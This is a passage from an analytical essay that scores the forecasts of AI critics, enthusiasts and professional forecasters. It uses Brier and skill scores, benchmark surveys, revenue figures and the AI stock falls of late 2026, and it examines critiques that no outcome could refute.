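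Luu corrected one unfair charge against Zitron. A Reddit user had said Zitron wrongly forecast that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months, but Zitron had written that it would either collapse or raise much more money, and it raised the money. Luu left this prediction out of the scores because a company with large losses almost has to do one or the other. Zitron later wrote that attaching dates to predictions "isn't super useful". Luu found fewer dated claims after that, and undated ones such as "It will burst eventually" can't be refuted and don't help readers plan.

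The timing of the review also worked against Zitron. Luu had results up to the middle of 2026 and wrote before the market fell in the autumn, when bubble forecasts looked their worst. Luu judged that OpenAI had so far met a forecast that Zitron had called egregious, but OpenAI has since cut a revenue forecast by $20 billion, so that judgment may need revising. A reviewer who started in November might be too generous to Zitron because the market had fallen. Scoring each forecast at its own deadline would avoid both problems.

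### The falls of late 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI lowered its revenue forecast and put off selling shares to the public until 2027. On 5 November the S&P 500, a broad index of large American companies, fell 4.4%, according to KIRO 7's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). Investors were worried about the cost of data centres and about new regulation after the midterm elections. The Nasdaq ended the day about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

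In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), published on 13 November, Marcus listed six-month falls of 29% for the chipmaker Nvidia, 35% for Oracle and 54% for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. He wrote that this looked to him like a bubble popping, but conceded that inflated valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer" than he had expected and that he could be wrong again. Three days later he said it looked like "game over" for the bubble, and doubted that Anthropic could easily sell its shares in the middle of a crash.

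Anthropic first sold shares to the public that Thursday and raised $81.3 billion, more than any company had raised in a first sale of shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares were offered at $83 and closed at just over $97 on a day when American indexes were at seven-month lows, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Tangermann put the company's market value at more than $1.3 trillion, well short of the $2 trillion people had once expected. Investors had lowered their expectations of Anthropic, but they still valued a company with huge losses at over a trillion dollars.

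Share prices fell again in December. Nvidia's shares lost 7.8% on the 4th, after a report that the company would miss a deadline for filing its accounts. Xinhua also reported that OpenAI's revenue was nearly 20% below its target for the quarter.

Whether this amounts to a burst bubble depends on which companies one counts. Oracle and CoreWeave each lost more than half their value, which is enough to call a burst bubble. The Nasdaq as a whole was only 12% to 13% below its record in early December, compared with a fall of more than three quarters between 2000 and 2002.

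Spending shows no sign of an AI winter yet. The four largest spenders expected to lay out 77% more in 2026 than in 2025. But companies plan data centres years ahead, so spending would fall later than share prices. Five companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by October, and the boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that more cash was going out than coming in, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). In the projection that INET cites, JPMorgan thought the industry could probably finance the $700 billion it needed in 2026 from cash and high-grade bonds, but that by 2030 it would need over $1.4 trillion a year, more than those sources could supply. If lenders become less willing to lend, annual investment could halve within a few years. Critics who now predict such a fall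 should say when they expect it.

The falls happened only partly for the reasons critics gave. In 2023 Marcus had argued that all AI companies were using similar methods and data, so OpenAI would not keep its lead, prices would drop and profits would be hard to make. All of this has happened, and OpenAI's missed targets are what he would have expected. His original argument did not include the midterm elections or the troubles at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November amid a scandal. But Marcus can fairly reply that Nvidia had been lending to and investing in its own customers, and that a boom needing such support is fragile.

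### Whether a late fall vindicates an early warning

If a crash comes in the autumn of 2026, someone who predicted one for each year since 2023 will have been wrong three times and right once. The Brier score is one way to weigh the wrong predictions against the right one.

If the forecaster gives a crash a 70% chance each year, each quiet year costs 0.7² = 0.49 and the year of the crash costs 0.3² = 0.09. The average is

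(0.49 + 0.49 + 0.49 + 0.09) / 4 = 0.39

Suppose a crash comes in the last of four years and each year's forecast is scored by its squared error, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives a 25% chance of a crash every year scores 0.0625 in each quiet year and 0.5625 in the last, for an average of 0.19. One who gives a 0% chance every year scores 0 for three years and then 1, the maximum penalty, for an average of 0.25.

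| Chance of a crash given each year | Cost of a quiet year | Cost of the crash year | Average | Implied chance of three quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 3% |
| 25% | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 42% |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 100% |

The forecaster who kept predicting a crash does worse than the one who never expected it, even though the crash came. The last column helps explain why. If the chance of a crash had been 70% every year, the probability of three years in a row without one would have been only 0.3³, or about 3%. After the second year without a crash, a forecaster should have begun to suspect that 70% was too high.

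These numbers are illustrative, because Marcus did not publish a probability each year and in some years declined to predict. They also depend on counting late 2026 as a crash. If it isn't one, the score for a 70% forecast rises to 0.49 and the score for a 25% forecast drops to 0.06.

An early warning of a crash can be worth publishing even when the probability is low, because a crash can ruin people who ignored the warning. A Brier score doesn't reflect this, since it treats all mistakes alike. A 25% chance of losing half one's savings is worth knowing about, but it should not be called "likely", because an exaggerated warning can also hurt people who act on it. An investor who sold a Nasdaq tracker fund in August 2024 and stayed out would have missed a gain of 37% by December 2026, even after the falls, though one who sold Oracle at the same time would have avoided a loss.

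Marcus deserves credit for his analysis of competition and profits, but not for the date he predicted. He set out the analysis three years before the falls, when it was unpopular. In November 2026 he wrote that the hard part had always been knowing when investors would notice the problem. If so, the right forecast in August 2024 was a modest probability for each of the next several years.

### Did disappointment follow enthusiasm?

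If AI fit Gartner's hype cycle, disappointment would follow the peak of enthusiasm. The firm placed generative AI at the peak in August 2023 and in the "trough of disillusionment" in 2025.

The launch of GPT-5 and the widely quoted report on failed pilots brought disappointment in 2025, but investors did not share it for long, if at all. The largest companies then increased their spending by more than in any earlier year, and share prices reached a record in October 2026, more than a year after the supposed trough began. Gartner's placements also reflect its own analysts' judgment, so they aren't an independent test of the curve.

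Newspaper coverage is a better test of the hype cycle, which has one dramatic peak. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) counted the articles about AI in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from 2010 to 2024. The counts have at least two peaks. There were few articles before 2016, and the number then rose to a peak in 2019, declined for a few years, and shot up in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT.

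The study then had three trained coders classify 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022, a year during the dip. They looked for hype rhetoric, such as comparisons of AI with fire or electricity, and disappointment rhetoric, meaning statements that AI had fallen short of earlier promises. Most articles used neither, but disappointment was more common than hype. One *New York Times* article described IBM's Watson as a sobering lesson in hubris. More than half of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, and only five mentioned mass job losses. The overall tone was still slightly favourable, with benefits dominant in 46% of articles and drawbacks in 37%. Vicsek and colleagues call this a moderate disappointment, or "disillusionment".

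These results give some support to the looser idea that disappointment follows enthusiasm. Floridi was also partly right, because journalists lost some interest after 2019, though they still wrote far more about AI than in the early 2010s. But coders read articles from only one year, so the study cannot show whether the tone was more enthusiastic in 2019. The three American newspapers it covered are also a small part of the public conversation, and the tone varied with whom reporters quoted. Benefits dominated in 71% of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, compared with 12% of articles that quoted no such person.

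The disillusioned year ended in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The boom that followed would have surprised anyone who had believed in the hype cycle in June and expected a slow climb towards routine use, or who had believed in a coming winter and expected funding to dry up.

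## How the critics compare with enthusiasts and professional forecasters

To judge the critics' forecasts, a scorer has to compare them with other people's answers to the same questions about the same years. The boom that followed ChatGPT surprised many people who had never called AI overhyped, so critics who missed it may have forecast no worse than anyone else. A critic's correct forecast about a later year may likewise have been what nearly everyone expected.

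### Two simple rules to beat

The other people may have done badly too, so the comparison also needs a fixed standard. Forecasting skill means improvement over a simple rule that anyone could apply without knowing the subject. If E is a forecaster's average error and E₀ is the rule's average error on the same questions, then

skill = 1 − E/E₀

The error can be the Brier score for yes-or-no questions and the gap between forecast and outcome for numbers. Skill is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one who only matches the rule, and negative for one who does worse than the rule.

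The simplest rule is "nothing changes": this year's figure will also be next year's, and whatever hasn't happened yet won't happen. A survey by the organisation AI Digest shows how easy this rule can be to beat. Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast AI's best scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results, including these four benchmarks:

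| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts missed by 10 percentage points on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 40, which gives the forecasters a skill of 0.75. OpenAI announced o3 while people were still answering, and o3's results raised two of the starting scores. The skill is 0.67 when measured from those higher scores.

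A more demanding rule is to assume that the recent trend continues, but the forecast then depends on which trend is chosen. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP with over 300 experts and 60 superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. In April 2026 the institute asked the panel to predict the length of the longest task that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The figure was then 1.5 hours. It would reach 3.5 hours if it doubled every 210 days, METR's historical rate for its usual 50% measure, and 5.6 hours if it doubled every 135 days, the 2025 rate.

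The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. Both are almost exactly what the slower trend implies. Before the survey closed, METR had measured just over three hours for a new Anthropic model.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters didn't beat a prediction that nothing would change or a prediction that the trend would continue, partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving numbers. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts helped a lot, but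 even the median didn't beat the trend. So a critic who does as well as a professional forecaster may still have shown no skill.

### The record of the enthusiasts

In March 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", and he made a similar guess in April. *2025 in AI predictions* grades the March forecast as mostly false, because the abilities of current systems are too uneven for a simple verdict. During 2025 Musk moved the date, saying that digital superintelligence, defined as smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". He will probably miss the new date too, since in November 2026 the best models still fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff.

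Ray Kurzweil has postponed forecasts in the same way. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years, medicine would be adding more than a year to remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he expected this around 2029, about 18 years later than he first predicted. Luu attributes the error to generous rounding. Kurzweil put the current gain at almost half a year annually, when it was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

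Luu, a strict grader, gave Kurzweil 7% on the list of predictions for which Kurzweil advertised 86% accuracy. The volunteers in *Assessing Kurzweil* graded a different set of his predictions much more generously. Luu judged Ed Zitron about as harshly as Kurzweil, but Kurzweil and Zitron answered different questions in different decades, so even a single grader can't rank them.

Executives' forecasts about 2025 are a better comparison for today's critics. Sam Altman thought AI agents might join the workforce that year. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger marks both forecasts as missed, along with Musk's guess and Hinton's advice about radiologists. Only one of its five settled forecasts had come true by September 2026. However, the ledger is a deliberate selection of the loudest predictions, which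 are more likely than most to be extreme.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025. Its own team graded them. The full-hit rate of 48% is well below Brooks's eight out of eight, but many of the forecasts were about specific and unlikely events within 12 months, such as a particular merger collapsing. The report notes that a forecaster who predicted nothing unusual would have scored well. Its 48% could therefore reflect more skill than a critic's 90%, though nobody has tested how the simple rules would score on its questions.

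Todd (2026) thinks the executives deserve more credit, writing in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that what company leaders promised within six months usually arrived within six to 18 months. Todd has long expected fast progress and may be inclined to forgive them. Musk's forecasts don't fit the pattern, but one by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, does. In January 2025 Hassabis said that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, within a year or a year and a half. OpenAI solved one of them, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, 20 months later. Hassabis had the wrong company and expected the result two months too soon, but a yes-or-no score would count his forecast as a complete failure, the same as one that was wrong by 30 years.

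### Forecasts of what AI could do

The 2022 tournament included four questions about AI's abilities. Three were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI did so in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
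|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (reading) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each outcome counts as an event that happened, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Both groups' scores are as bad as those of most of the critics' forecasts of a plateau. However, they cover only four related questions, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38. The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper by 2024 than it did.

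Other contests of that period had similar results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a contest that the statistician Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated benchmark scores. By the second year the AI experts had improved, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined 69 settled questions and found that forecasters on the platform Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

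The exception was 2025. The median forecasts in AI Digest's survey were close to the results, and some well-informed people expected too much. Cotra, who came third of the 421, overestimated nearly every benchmark. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 that ends in superintelligence, also predicted faster progress than occurred. In early 2026, two of its authors estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted. They later raised this to about 75%. Marcus also reported his best results for 2025, so a critic scored only on that year would look better than one scored on the whole period.

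Forecasts for 2026 were mostly too low again. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, predicted in 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Most of the panel predicted a lower score. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and by September 2026 it was 94%.

In January 2026 Cotra listed five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of managing that year and five that it had about a 20% chance of managing. By mid-August, according to Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, AI had done two of the likely tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at that summer's Olympiad. It was not close to organising a wedding for 100 guests, one of the unlikely tasks. Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected. Cotra's median forecast for METR's 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Public models reached up to 27 hours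 on harder tasks in November, so that forecast was only a little low.

Almost everyone's forecasts about research mathematics were badly wrong. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. Todd himself gave a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. In August and September 2025, the experts on the LEAP panel gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030.

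Some of the panel's forecasters reasoned much like the critics in their written explanations. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that people with low forecasts often argued that language models could never do such work, because the models match patterns and the problems need deep creativity. Several wanted entirely new designs and mentioned neurosymbolic systems, which Marcus also recommends. Their agreement only weakly confirmed the critics' view, because it rested on the same reasons.

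Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did better. In 2025 he thought world-class AI mathematicians would probably emerge within a year. Todd names him among the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics, and reports that Marcus called a forecast Schmidt made that July "pure fantasy".

The panel's question will also produce misleading scores. It counts a problem as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, agrees, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. A solution from September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028, so the answer for 2027 will be no. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030 because of this rule. Someone who gave 2% for 2027 because they believe language models only match patterns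 will receive the same excellent score for that year.

### Forecasts of how fast people would use it

*AI 2027* agreed with Marcus rather than Altman about office agents in 2025. It predicted that agents would be impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice, that personal assistants would have trouble attracting users, and that specialised coding agents would begin to transform programming. Lifland and Kokotajlo judge these predictions broadly correct, and the predictions are more specific than Marcus's about where agents would succeed. People who expected superintelligence within a few years could therefore foresee the problems of 2025 as clearly as a critic did.

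On driverless cars, Brooks was far more accurate than the car executives whose promises he collected. It is too early to compare him with forecasters, because the LEAP panel predicted the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars would provide in 2027. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024. The median expert expected 7.3%, which requires the share to triple every year. Mayland expected 2.2%, which requires it to double every year, and thought that city-by-city regulation and manufacturing would slow the rollout, much as Brooks argues.

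Forecasters have sometimes underestimated adoption. Todd reports that most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. They also correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. On future jobs, the experts are closer to the critics than to Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* gives a median expert forecast for 2030 of 2% growth in white-collar jobs. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years.

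### Forecasts about money

The respondents to AI Digest's survey expected more from AI than most people do. Half thought that machines would be able to do every human job better and more cheaply by 2030. Yet their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. (Annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12.) The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI doubts that this explains the whole error. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew nearly fivefold from the corrected starting figure of about $6.4 billion. Forecasts based on the usual trend would also have been too low.

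Cotra's forecast of $17 billion was also far too low. The superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027* was closer for 2025, predicting $18 billion for the leading company when OpenAI reached about $20 billion. But it predicted only $38 billion for September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of around $65 billion a year. Todd is a rare exception, whose prediction of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 now looks too high.

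No critic gave a comparable revenue figure. Widder and Hicks, Marcus, and Zitron argued that income would not cover the spending, but the surveys covered only income, so forecasters were not asked about the critics' best financial argument. Some LEAP panellists made it themselves. When explaining why they expected AI to use less electricity than others did, many wrote that companies were losing too much money to keep building data centres.

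Marcus suggested that the valuations of AI companies could start to fall in 2025. *AI 2027* made a roughly comparable forecast, that they would reach $500 billion in June of that year, and OpenAI reached that figure in October. Enthusiasts have also made sceptical forecasts about investment that proved wrong. The State of AI Report's worst recent miss, by its own account, was a prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off.

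### The few questions that match

The table includes every question on which a critic and someone else made roughly comparable forecasts, and two that show what is missing.

| Question | Critics | Enthusiasts | Forecasters | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: AI equal to any person by the end of 2025 | Marcus, no: right | Musk, probably: wrong | None for 2025 | Close |
| Capability: world-class AI mathematics within about a year of mid-2025 | Marcus, "fantasy": wrong | Schmidt, likely: right | LEAP experts, 10% for a Millennium problem by 2027: too low | Close for Marcus and Schmidt |
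| Capability: Olympiad gold by 2025 | None | None dated and comparable | 2.3% and 8.6%: too low | None |
| Deployment: dependable office agents in 2025 | Marcus, no: right | Altman, perhaps: wrong | *AI 2027*, no: right | Close for all three |
| Deployment: driverless cars by 2025 | Brooks, slow: right | Car executives, fast: wrong | None | Rough |
| Money: AI companies' revenue in 2025 | No figure | None | AI Digest survey, $16 billion: too low | None |
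| Money: AI companies' value in 2025 | Marcus, might fall: wrong | None | *AI 2027*, sharp rise: right, but four months early | Rough |

Critics beat enthusiasts on both deployment questions and split the two capability questions with them. That fits the idea that critics are better at judging deployment than capability, but only three rows match closely. All three depend on Marcus, and none involves an STS scholar.

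Those three rows are just enough to show how a skill score works. As before, flat statements count as 90%, "likely" or "probably" as 70%, and weaker hedges as 60%. Marcus's average penalty is 0.28, and the three enthusiasts' is 0.31. The rule "nothing changes", also at 90%, gives the same three answers as Marcus, so it scores 0.28 too. His skill relative to that rule is therefore zero, and the enthusiasts' is −0.13. The enthusiasts came this close only because they hedged, as flat statements would have given them a penalty of 0.54.

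The same problem applies to Brooks's eight successful "no earlier than" dates, because someone who always predicted no change would also have got all eight right. To show that he can forecast better than that, and not only better than the car executives, he would need to correctly predict when things do happen.

A fairer test would put the same questions to critics and enthusiasts in advance. Carlini (2025), a computer security researcher, did something like this by asking readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. The readers ranged from people expecting imminent AGI to people who thought language models would never be useful, and they mostly answered with ranges they were 90% sure would contain the result. The questions are still open, but the ranges were already too narrow, because on how well AI would do in programming contests, no result could fall inside more than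 half of them. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, among both sceptics and enthusiasts.

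## Critiques that no outcome could refute

A scorer can compare critics with forecasters only where both have answered the same question, but many critiques of AI make unscorable claims, which no outcome could refute. Some give no date, and some rely on a word that the critic can redefine after the event. Others describe what a model is internally, or who gains from it today, and predict nothing. This is not always a fault, since a historian can explain why a company made a promise without needing to predict anything.

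### Bubbles without a date

In September 2025 the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow gave a lecture on AI at Cornell University. Afterwards a young man asked whether he meant that a third of the stock market depended on seven AI companies with no way to become profitable, and that this bubble would burst and take the economy with it. Doctorow answered "Yes, that's right," according to his account in *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh* (2025). Neither the question nor the answer included a year, so if the bubble is still intact in 2035, Doctorow can say that it has yet to burst. Luu found that Ed Zitron's forecasts have moved in the same way.

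Nobody knows the date of a crash in advance, but a critic can admit that and still make a testable claim by giving a chance per year. If a bubble has a chance h of bursting in each year, its chance of surviving n years is

(1 − h)ⁿ

If the bubble has a 20% chance of bursting each year, it has a 33% chance of lasting five years and an 11% chance of lasting ten. A critic who gave that rate would look increasingly wrong with each year that passed without a crash. If the critic gives no rate, readers have nothing to plan with. A missing date is a real fault in a crash warning, because the warning is meant to get people to act before the crash.

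A date alone does not guarantee a good test. In Remmelt and Marcus, *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt, who opposes the AI companies, bets $5,000 against $25,000 that the market will crash by the end of 2026. (The Marcus here is a trader and forecaster, not Gary Marcus.) Those stakes imply a chance of one in six. Remmelt put his chance of winning at about a quarter, and the trader put it at about 4%. They agreed that at least two of three things would count as a crash:

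- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

Remmelt has in effect lost the bet. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion by the end of 2025. Even Zitron's estimate of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, $3.6 billion, is nine times the threshold, and Luu recounts that the spreadsheet Zitron used left out some weeks. But Remmelt had also written that a crash would most plausibly hit investment, while subscription revenue might largely hold up. All three criteria measure revenue, so the crash he thought most likely would not have won him the bet. Oracle's shares could lose more than half their value in 2026 without affecting the result. His broader forecast, that a crash is likely by 2029, is still open.

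### Words that can change their meaning

Gary Marcus titled a 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". In December 2024, in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, he wrote that his whole point about diminishing returns was that current gains were smaller than those of 2020 to 2022, and that no sceptic had ever said there were no gains at all. As evidence of diminishing returns, he cited Google's Gemini 2, which scored 35.1 on a benchmark where Gemini 1.5 had scored 34.3.

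Predicting smaller gains is reasonable, and a scorer can check the prediction. But evidence of smaller gains is much easier to find than evidence of a wall. Steady progress at a reduced pace would refute a wall and confirm diminishing returns, so an author who can choose between the two readings afterwards is wrong only if progress keeps its pace or speeds up. In an email to the journalist Casey Newton, Marcus made another prediction that would be hard to refute. He wrote that AI would definitely improve, but that generative AI might or might not, and that if it did, the reason would probably be something "beyond more data and compute". Developers change many things between one model and the next, so after any advance, a reader who looks for a change other than scale will find one. Marcus could have made his prediction testable by naming the change beforehand and saying how much of the gain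 it had to explain.

Critics have used "driverless" just as loosely. Brooks came to count remote advice against Waymo, and Marcus wrote in the same December 2024 essay that 97% of the world still had no driverless cars. That is a fair reply to an executive who had promised them everywhere, but not to someone who said they would work in San Francisco. Waymo could open in another 50 cities without refuting Marcus's objection.

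Doctorow (2026) argues in *Swapping money for expertise* that even the meaning of "AI" has changed every five to ten years since the mid-1950s, which makes it hard to say what the current version can do. A critic who says "AI" has failed may mean chatbots, while an enthusiast replies by citing a protein-folding program. Enthusiasts redefine terms too. The essayist Fredrik deBoer accuses Sam Altman and others of loosening the definition of AGI so that disappointing products won't hurt their companies' share prices.

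Definitions often change for good reasons, as people learn which distinctions are important. But it is a mistake to make a prediction under one definition and take credit for it under another. Authors can avoid this by deciding borderline cases in advance, such as whether a car counts as driverless if it needs a remote worker's help when a traffic light is out.

### What a model is, whatever it does

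In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, a reply to the political scientist Yascha Mounk, deBoer argues that language models are stochastic parrots because of how they work. "It doesn't matter what LLMs can do," he writes. In his view, they do not reason, and "there is no mental space in which reasoning could occur."

Taken alone, Bender and Koller's argument that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning is a claim about the system's inner nature. Whether a machine understands what it writes may affect how far people should hold it responsible or accept its explanations. But a philosopher can defend such a claim without predicting any behaviour, and anyone scoring forecasts should then leave it out.

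DeBoer doesn't leave it there, though. A few sentences later he writes that a video game console from 1978 had recently thrashed ChatGPT at chess because ChatGPT "literally cannot reason". Now behaviour counts after all, at least when the model loses. The rules of probability forbid this. Let H be the claim that the model can't reason and E the event that it loses at chess. Then

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

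The left side is a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities on the right, so if a defeat makes H more likely, a victory has to make it less likely. DeBoer can't treat the claim as independent of anything a model does and also treat the chess game as evidence for it. The game was also a strange choice because the winner was a simple chess program, which few people would credit with reasoning either.

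DeBoer's standard for errors has a similar problem. He considers hallucination a problem however rarely it happens. A model could meet that standard only by being perfect, and no human expert meets it. In the same passage, he also claims that hallucinations were getting worse as models became more powerful, which can be tested because it is a claim about a rate.

A claim about AI's inner nature becomes a fault when a critic uses it to support a forecast but doesn't let the forecast's failure count against it. A long footnote to deBoer's essay sketches how the boom might end, with models remaining "fundamentally autocomplete engines", investors tiring of waiting for something better, several companies' first share sales flopping, and layoffs spreading. DeBoer calls this scenario chancy and merely plausible, and gives no dates, so Anthropic's record share sale in November 2026 does not prove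 him wrong. But if companies prosper and models keep improving, he should become less confident in both the scenario and the premise that models are autocomplete engines.

### Claims about power

In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer think critics should spend less time on whether AI works. They define hype as a promise that a tool can do something when it can't or won't, so calling something hype is a technical claim about feasibility. They accept that correcting false claims is worthwhile, and they admire many of the people who do it, but they argue that hardly any of the problems would disappear if all the hype did.

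Their main example, from 2025, is a US State Department programme called "Catch and Revoke", which uses AI to scan social media and cancel people's visas over what they have said. Such a tool will flag the wrong people, and a hype critic would count every mistake against it. Blix and Glimmer ask what the programme is for. If officials want more deportations and quieter foreign students, wrongly flagging people increases deportations, and the unpredictability helps keep students quiet because anybody might be next. They cite the arrest of Mahmoud Khalil. Immigration agents came to arrest him over a cancelled student visa, learned that he was a permanent resident, and arrested him anyway.

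This argument makes no forecast. It is about present motives and effects, so its truth doesn't depend on whether AI improves. Evidence could still count against it, such as records of officials hurrying to correct wrong matches, or surveys finding that students speak as freely as before. Khalil's case shows that agents carried on after discovering one error, which is much weaker than showing that the department wanted an error-prone tool. Historians routinely use documents and testimony to weigh claims of this sort.

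Blix and Glimmer do make a prediction about wages. They argue that employers can use AI to frighten workers even if it does the work badly, because the belief that a substitute exists lowers pay. They compare AI with fast fashion and IKEA furniture, which captured markets by being a little worse and much cheaper, and they expect AI versions of coding, tutoring and therapy to depress wages in the same way. Widder and Hicks had made a similar point about empty threats. Blix and Glimmer give no date for their prediction, but a reader could easily choose one and compare pay in occupations exposed to AI with pay elsewhere.

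Radiologists are an early counterexample. They have heard since 2016 that software would replace them, yet their pay rose steeply because demand for scans was growing and the threat had little force. What workers should do also depends on whether AI can do their jobs. A union can call the employer's bluff if the AI can't do the work, but might do better to bargain over retraining and severance pay if it can. Blix and Glimmer are right that a bad tool can do harm, but the people they want to help still need to know how well it works.

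### Criti-hype

In his 2021 critique of what he called criti-hype, Lee Vinsel argued that critics who turn a company's boasts into warnings share the company's assumption that the product works. Their warnings can serve as free advertising, because they make the product sound powerful and therefore worth buying.

In *Future Fatigue*, the artist and researcher Salvaggio (2025) extends the charge to people who expect AI to fail, counting "faith in market crashes" as part of the hype, along with faith in AGI. He argues that people who are sure a crash will end the hype have no reason to work on regulation and can ignore the harms that AI is causing now. He also thinks a crash would change less than they hope, because hype sets a society's priorities as well as its share prices, and those priorities can persist after share prices fall.

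Vinsel's term "criti-hype" usefully names a common mistake, but applying it to a warning does not prove the warning is mistaken. A warning can sound exactly like a sales pitch and still be correct. Judging it requires evidence about the technology, and that evidence changes. In 2021, a warning that machines would soon produce fluent propaganda on any subject might have sounded like a start-up's brochure. By 2025, Blix and Glimmer could write that AI's ability to mass-produce such text was indisputable. Anyone who calls a warning criti-hype therefore makes a small forecast that the capability will not arrive soon enough to justify the worry.

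### The case against scoring critics

STS scholars have a broader reply to all attempts at scoring. It draws on van Lente's work on promises and on Brown and Michael's decision to study expectations without judging whether they come true. In outline it runs:

1. Hype critique analyses what promises do in the present.
2. Expectations are performative, so they help to make or prevent the future they describe.
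3. A warning that succeeds may therefore prevent the thing it warned of.
4. So accuracy is the wrong test of a critique.

Much STS work studies the present. Galanos's account of the supermarket robot, for example, would be just as valid if shop robots succeeded next year. But calling a promise hype usually also makes a claim about the technology, unless hype is defined neutrally, as Galanos defines it. Claims about the effects of hype need checking too. If hype has drawn money away from better projects, it should be possible to name some of them and show that they lost funding.

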